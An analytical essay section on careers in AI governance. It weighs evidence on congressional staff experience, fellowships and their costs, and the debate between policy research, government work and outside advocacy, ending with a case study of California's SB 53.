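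Crosson, Lorenz and colleagues (2018) studied staff experience directly in *How Experienced Legislative Staff Contribute to Effective Lawmaking*. They used a score that measures how far each House member's bills advance, giving important bills more weight. The average score is 1. Comparing the same members across Congresses from 1997 onwards, they found that five more years of combined staff experience was associated with a rise of only about 3% in the score, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). The association was much larger for committee chairs, for whom an extra seven and a half years was associated with a rise of a full point, roughly equivalent to one more major bill becoming law.

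The experience of a member's longest-serving legislative aide mattered more than the staff's combined experience. Five more years for that one aide was associated with a 17% higher score (95% confidence interval 5% to 29%). First-term members also scored about 11% higher with five more years of combined staff experience, but that estimate compares different members, so it may partly reflect more motivated legislators hiring better staff. Even comparisons within one member's career could be skewed if members hire experienced aides when they are about to push a big bill.

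Two other studies had broadly similar findings. Ommundsen (2023), in *The Institution's Knowledge*, found that Senate committees got more done when their senior staff had more experience, and less when their junior staff had more experience. LegBranch's *Losing staff can make you a less effective lawmaker* reports that leaders of the Democratic Study Group, a staff organisation shared by House members, had been considerably better than other Democrats at getting bills past committees. They lost much of that advantage after the House abolished such organisations in 1995.

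These results suggest that the most valuable aides have a decade of experience or work for a committee chair, while faster routes such as fellowships and short degrees produce people with a year or two. A newcomer can still be very good at the job, as the immediate effects in Kao and Ji's study suggest. Someone who understands AI may bring knowledge that a veteran lacks, though nobody seems to have tested this. The studies also count legislative output without assessing whether the resulting laws were any good, which is what people worried about AI most need to know.

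### What placements do for careers

Fellowships seem to get people into government. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) compared how employment changed over time for fellows in four American programmes and for finalists who did not take part, 2,141 people in total. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to hold a government job, and a smaller gap lasted at least eight years.

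The comparison is much better than counting where alumni work, though the programmes may have picked the finalists who were most determined to work in government. It also shows that a fellowship isn't the only way into government, since 57% of the finalists who weren't selected later worked there. None of the four was an AI programme, and "government" included any federal, state or local job.

Other figures vary with the programme and with what people count. FedManager's *New Report Explores Early Innovation Fellowship Programs and Government Employment Outcomes* covers three technology fellowships from the 2010s and reports that 17% of fellows stayed in government, which it treats as too few. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, by contrast, advertises that 100% of its alumni went on to full-time policy or public service jobs or to graduate programmes. That category could include a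 think tank job or a PhD, and Horizon doesn't compare its alumni with similar people it turned down.

A government post may change a senior person's career less. After a 2023 executive order, federal agencies had to appoint chief AI officers to coordinate their use of AI and manage its risks. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, an October 2026 study of 27 people who had left the job, found that it mostly reinforced their existing careers and did not redirect them. The study is weak evidence about new graduates because it is small and has no comparison group. It also covers the officers' careers, not what they achieved in office.

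### The costs

Congressional staff often work more than 60 hours a week when Congress is in session, and the average House aide in Kao and Ji's data earned just under $45,000 a year. Their jobs also depend on their boss winning elections. But pay may not be the main reason they leave. Brant (2024), in *Polarization and the Ties That Bind*, interviewed and surveyed congressional staff and concluded that polarisation was driving them out by making the work less satisfying. If so, higher salaries wouldn't keep many AI specialists on the Hill.

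Party affiliation also limits which jobs people can get. Congressional staff nearly always work for one party, and few switch. According to 80,000 Hours, even a past donation can effectively lock someone into one party for many jobs. A student who gives $50 to a candidate may unknowingly rule out jobs with the other party for years.

80,000 Hours also considers accidental harm more likely in government than in most other governance work. An official might tie AI safety to one political camp, falsely reassure people that someone is managing the risks, or suppress very useful technology. Governments are slow to reverse mistakes, whereas a think tank can withdraw a bad report. The risk seems real, but anyone weighing it also has to consider what the next candidate would have done in the job and the bad policies that officials say they spend much of their time stopping.

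Outside funding also attracts criticism. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying through Horizon for AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that this would focus lawmakers on speculative catastrophes and steer them towards rules that suited the leading AI companies. A month later The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) was more favourable, presenting Horizon as a way to supply government with "tech-savvy public servants". But the Politico story is an example of the backlash that Ngo wrote about in 2024, and even fellows who do excellent work may have to explain who funds them.

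### How long it takes

Someone who starts a master's degree in autumn 2027 would finish their first staff job in 2031 if they spend one year on the degree, one on a fellowship and two in the job. If the degree and fellowship take two years each and the job takes three, they would finish in 2034. The two to three years in the job is 80,000 Hours' figure for a strong performer, and neither timeline allows for gaps or failed applications.

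If the important decisions come within three to five years of that November 2025 guide, they fall between late 2028 and late 2030. In late 2028, someone on the fast version has just begun the fellowship, and someone on the slow version is still a student. By late 2030, the first has been in a staff job for about a year, and the second is about halfway through the fellowship. The only one of these plans that clearly works on this timeline is to skip the master's and start as a congressional intern in early 2027, which could lead to an influential job by 2029 or 2030.

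If AGI arrives around 2040 instead, the fast version leaves nine years to use the experience and the slow one leaves six. The three years saved then matter less than whether the person stays. Average tenure on the Hill is 3.1 years, so most people on either schedule would leave well before 2040, unless they moved to a committee, an agency or another job where they could still use what they learned.

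## The case for research and for outside pressure

Government experience is most valuable if AI governance mainly lacks people who can get proposals through government. If it mainly lacks good proposals, a capable person should probably be writing them at a think tank or university. If good proposals exist but politicians don't want to act on them, the most useful work may be outside pressure, which includes advocacy, campaigning, lobbying and other ways of influencing government without working in it. People in the field have argued about whether skilled people, good proposals or political will is scarcest since the day Ngo's post appeared.

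### Proposals or public support?

That day, Peter Park commented on *AGI safety career advice* that a lack of public support was holding governance ideas back, and suggested that Ngo add raising awareness of AGI's dangers as a category of work. Ngo replied by pointing to the shortage of concrete proposals. He added that, to the extent support was lacking, he expected it to grow by default as companies released more powerful systems.

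Park replied that support might grow as Ngo expected but still come too late. Ngo's own list of topics included tracking AI chips worldwide and monitoring data centres. These were probably infeasible in 2023 and might remain so until a critical mass of people had become worried, and a catastrophe could happen before then.

Another commenter, Akash, thought the field was short of both but that extra effort should go into raising awareness and political support because fewer people worked on them. Ngo said he hadn't seen any concrete proposals and asked for a link to one. He didn't count telling AI companies to pass safety tests as a concrete proposal unless somebody had described the tests. He said advances in AI that spring had produced a huge amount of political will "for free", and the best the field could do with it was to call for a six-month pause, which he considered deeply flawed.

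Akash replied that many laws start out vague and leave an agency to work out the details, so a licensing body modelled on the US drug regulator, or a treaty modelled on nuclear inspections, was concrete enough to start collecting support. Akash also thought that the field had that spring lacked relationships with the relevant people, and that seeking support was partly a way to meet people who know how to turn an idea into a bill. This was the closest anyone in the exchange came to saying that the field needed people with government experience.

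Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a proposal. In 2023, the field had several that set out a goal and a rough mechanism, but very few drafted as text that a legislator could introduce.

Ngo's forecast about public support has held up fairly well. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely US voters, found that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation, and that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But voters can hold these views without caring enough to change their vote. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a 2026 essay by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, notes that only about 1% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup polling.

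Politicians are moving faster. According to the same essay, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. The number doubles roughly every five and a half months. At that rate, half of Congress would have done so by late 2027, though the trend may well not continue. The author counts only about three members who push for safety even when they lose something by it.

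### The case for research

Officials can't use a proposal until somebody has worked it out in detail. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends, as Ngo did in 2018, doing this work before a crisis, by preparing blueprints for rules that politicians would reject today. A researcher outside government can spend months on a law that nobody in office wants, if a funder agrees, but an official seldom can. Ngo's advice to master one topic therefore suits a research job better than most government jobs.

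The details can be surprisingly hard to get right. The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington advocacy group, wrote a model bill that would create a new AI safety office, and people kept asking which department would run it. The group studied the organisation charts of three departments, talked to employees of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and learned that the institute doesn't regulate and had no interest in enforcing safety rules. It concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new regulatory office, which is also what Senator Mitt Romney proposed in December 2024. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, said a literature review wouldn't have turned this up. His staff didn't have to work at the institute to learn it, because they could ask people who did, though a former Commerce official could presumably have told them in an afternoon.

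Research organisations also train people for policy work. GovAI (2026), a think tank founded at Yale in 2016, says it has opened a permanent Washington office and hopes to expand its US policy research team from five people to dozens. Thirty fellows have joined its full-time, three-month Washington programme, which is meant to speed up their policy careers. It also runs a part-time programme for people who work in Congress, the executive branch or think tanks.

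The part-time programme suggests a faster way to produce people who understand both AI and government. An experienced committee aide can probably learn enough about AI in a few months to judge a proposal, whereas an AI specialist may need years to learn what the aide knows. If so, the field could get some of the government experience it needs by teaching experienced government staff about AI.

The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, received 3,700 applications for its 2026 AI safety policy fellowship. Its *Meet the Fellows Exploring Public Policy at the AI Frontier* (2026) describes the fellows' job as turning ideas into detailed policy, for example on how to evaluate advanced models for government use. With that many applicants, the field can hardly be short of willing people, but it may still be short of able ones. In memos for a February 2026 summit, AI safety leaders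 broadly agreed that the field lacked talent more than money.

Neither organisation reports how many of its proposals governments have adopted, which is what someone choosing research to influence policy would most want to know. American research charities also face legal limits on lobbying. They can argue that one policy is better than another, but others usually have to do most of the work of getting it passed.

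### The case for outside pressure

The CeSIA essay argues that people already know many ways to make AI safer that companies and governments don't apply. Its best example is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which makes it harder to buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus. Experts have recommended this for years, it costs relatively little, and the US government's AI action plan mentions it, yet governments haven't made it compulsory. Another paper on the benefits of screening probably wouldn't change that.

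The author blames a lack of awareness and estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. The proposed remedy is to have those conversations repeatedly. The author admits to running an organisation that does this work and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly.

The essay's main figures are accurate, but they support its conclusion less than they seem to. One is that industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did. Its source, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023), counted 97 such meetings by senior Commission officials: 84 with companies and trade associations, 12 (12%) with civil society and one with academics. Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access?* puts civil society's share of the next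 Commission's meetings, on all subjects, at 16%, so AI seems to be a fairly ordinary case of corporate access.

*Byte by byte* also describes how companies used that access. Meta gave EU governments a 134-page document that set out the competing drafts of the EU's AI Act in columns, alongside Meta's preferred wording. A campaigner who brought only a general warning to a meeting would have had much less to offer.

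The essay also cites a survey of people attending the February summit, and correctly reports that advocacy and "policy and governance" came near the top. The 58 respondents could each choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, and only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of fourteen. But policy and governance presumably includes research and government jobs, so the result is poor evidence for moving people from research into advocacy. The organisers also chose whom to invite, and one critic thought the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject.

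US AI governance has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate, based on Green-Lowe's count of 202.5 full-time research posts and 55.75 in advocacy. Green-Lowe would prefer at least one advocate per researcher. Without new hires, that would take only about 73 researchers moving into advocacy, so one person's choice could matter a good deal. But the count doesn't show what the right ratio is, and Green-Lowe had an obvious interest in the answer.

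In a series of LessWrong posts in 2025, Green-Lowe argued that many sensible ideas are "orphaned" because nobody takes them to the people who could enact them, and he listed eleven. For example, GovAI had proposed in 2020 that AI companies promise in advance to share most of any enormous profits, but nobody had written a clause that a company could adopt. Legal researchers had suggested in 2021 that the government promise not to prosecute AI companies under competition law for discussing minimum safety standards, but nobody had drafted the necessary letter.

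These examples support Ngo's case about as much as Green-Lowe's. An idea with no text and nobody responsible for it isn't a concrete proposal by Ngo's standard, and Green-Lowe advised researchers to draft the missing documents. Green-Lowe adds that good drafts don't spread on their own, so somebody has to keep showing them to politicians and their staff. One commenter objected that the field should have far more ideas than drafts, since many ideas turn out to be impractical or harmful on closer inspection. That seems right, but most of the eleven ideas went undrafted even though nobody had inspected them closely and rejected them.

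Advocacy can work even with very few people. The CeSIA essay describes how one campaigner from ControlAI, an advocacy group, got a cross-party group of Canadian MPs to sign a public statement, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Hearings fall far short of legislation, but few people could claim to have achieved as much after two years in a government job.

Whittlestone suggests designing policies that reduce AI risk and also serve goals politicians already have, so that progress doesn't depend on changing anyone's mind. For instance, most governments want to be ready for cyberattacks on power and water systems, and the same preparations would help with some AI disasters. Finding these overlaps requires knowing what particular ministries are trying to do, which gives former officials an advantage over researchers and campaigners. This is roughly what we would expect from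 80,000 Hours' claim about implementation.

### Polarisation and money

According to the CeSIA essay's summary, Ngo worries that raising the alarm can speed up the race when advocates have no concrete proposals. The essay's author partly agrees, but thinks advocates now have plenty of clear requests to make, such as proper enforcement of the EU's code of practice for AI developers.

A clear request can still do badly if it becomes attached to one political camp. In *The Flood*, Leicht worries that newly rich AI company employees may soon give large sums to a few visible safety groups, making them an easy target for opponents. His example is the 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. One political funding network spent heavily to elect Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and a rival pro-industry network spent heavily to stop him. Bores lost to the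 favourite. Leicht thinks politicians are learning from such fights to avoid the subject of AI.

A commenter on the CeSIA essay drew the opposite lesson because Bores lost by about four points when people had expected ten to fifteen, though one primary isn't enough to show which lesson is right.

Leicht's better example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have created a federal version of the strongest state laws on advanced AI, in exchange for overriding many other state AI laws. Leading safety groups rejected the exchange, and one group ran advertisements against Trahan, including an ad that ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, fears that other politicians with unusual ideas will now keep them to themselves.

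Politicians were willing to publicly back a detailed proposal, and outside pressure was one of the obstacles to it, though the groups may have been right to hold out for a better deal. Someone who joins an advocacy group will probably spend some of their time opposing bills supported by other people who are worried about AI.

Leicht still wants advocacy, but from more groups with different politics and requests, so that no single defeat discredits the whole subject. He is more sceptical of a mass movement. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he worries that one would take up popular causes such as child safety and limits on data centres, and drop extinction risk. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies in the same article that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and the groups that organise will shape the result. Both could be right, in which case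 safety advocates have to join coalitions whose other members don't share their main concern.

### California's SB 53

Official records from 2025 show roughly what researchers, outside groups and legislators each contributed to SB 53. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator, took an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. It would have required developers to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his veto message, in which he accepted the need for safety rules but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI.

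Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their final report in June 2025. They drew on case studies, empirical research and modelling, and strongly emphasised transparency. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged Wiener to go ahead. In early July he expanded SB 53, which the Senate had already passed 37 to 0, to require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

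Three outside groups sponsored the bill: Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors often propose a bill and help get it passed. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the Senate's final vote, lists the three groups as the bill's source. In a press release on the July changes, Encode AI (2025) said the new provisions drew on the experts' recommendations, so the sponsors were campaigning for a text based partly on research the governor had requested.

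Wiener's office carried the bill. In July the Assembly committee added more of the experts' recommendations, including yearly outside audits from 2030, but the audits were gone by September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the concessions to opponents. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, the full rules now covered only developers with revenue above $500 million instead of $100 million, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. Anthropic supported the bill by then, while several technology trade groups still opposed it or wanted further changes. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states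 in his signing statement.

If Newsom's stated reason for the veto was his real one, research explains why he signed SB 53 after vetoing the earlier bill. But SB 53 also required much less of companies, which may have mattered more. The audits more clearly failed for political reasons. Experts had recommended them and the committee had written them into the bill, but they didn't have enough political support to survive the opposition. Wiener and the people around him, who had been through a veto the year before, had to decide what to give up so that the rest could pass.

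The records can't show which of these people had the most useful career. Nobody knows whether the bill would have passed without its sponsors, or with less experienced aides in Wiener's office. The committee's analyses credit organisations but don't show who wrote each clause or whether the sponsors' staff had worked in the legislature before. If some had, part of the influence that looks like outside pressure came from experience in government.
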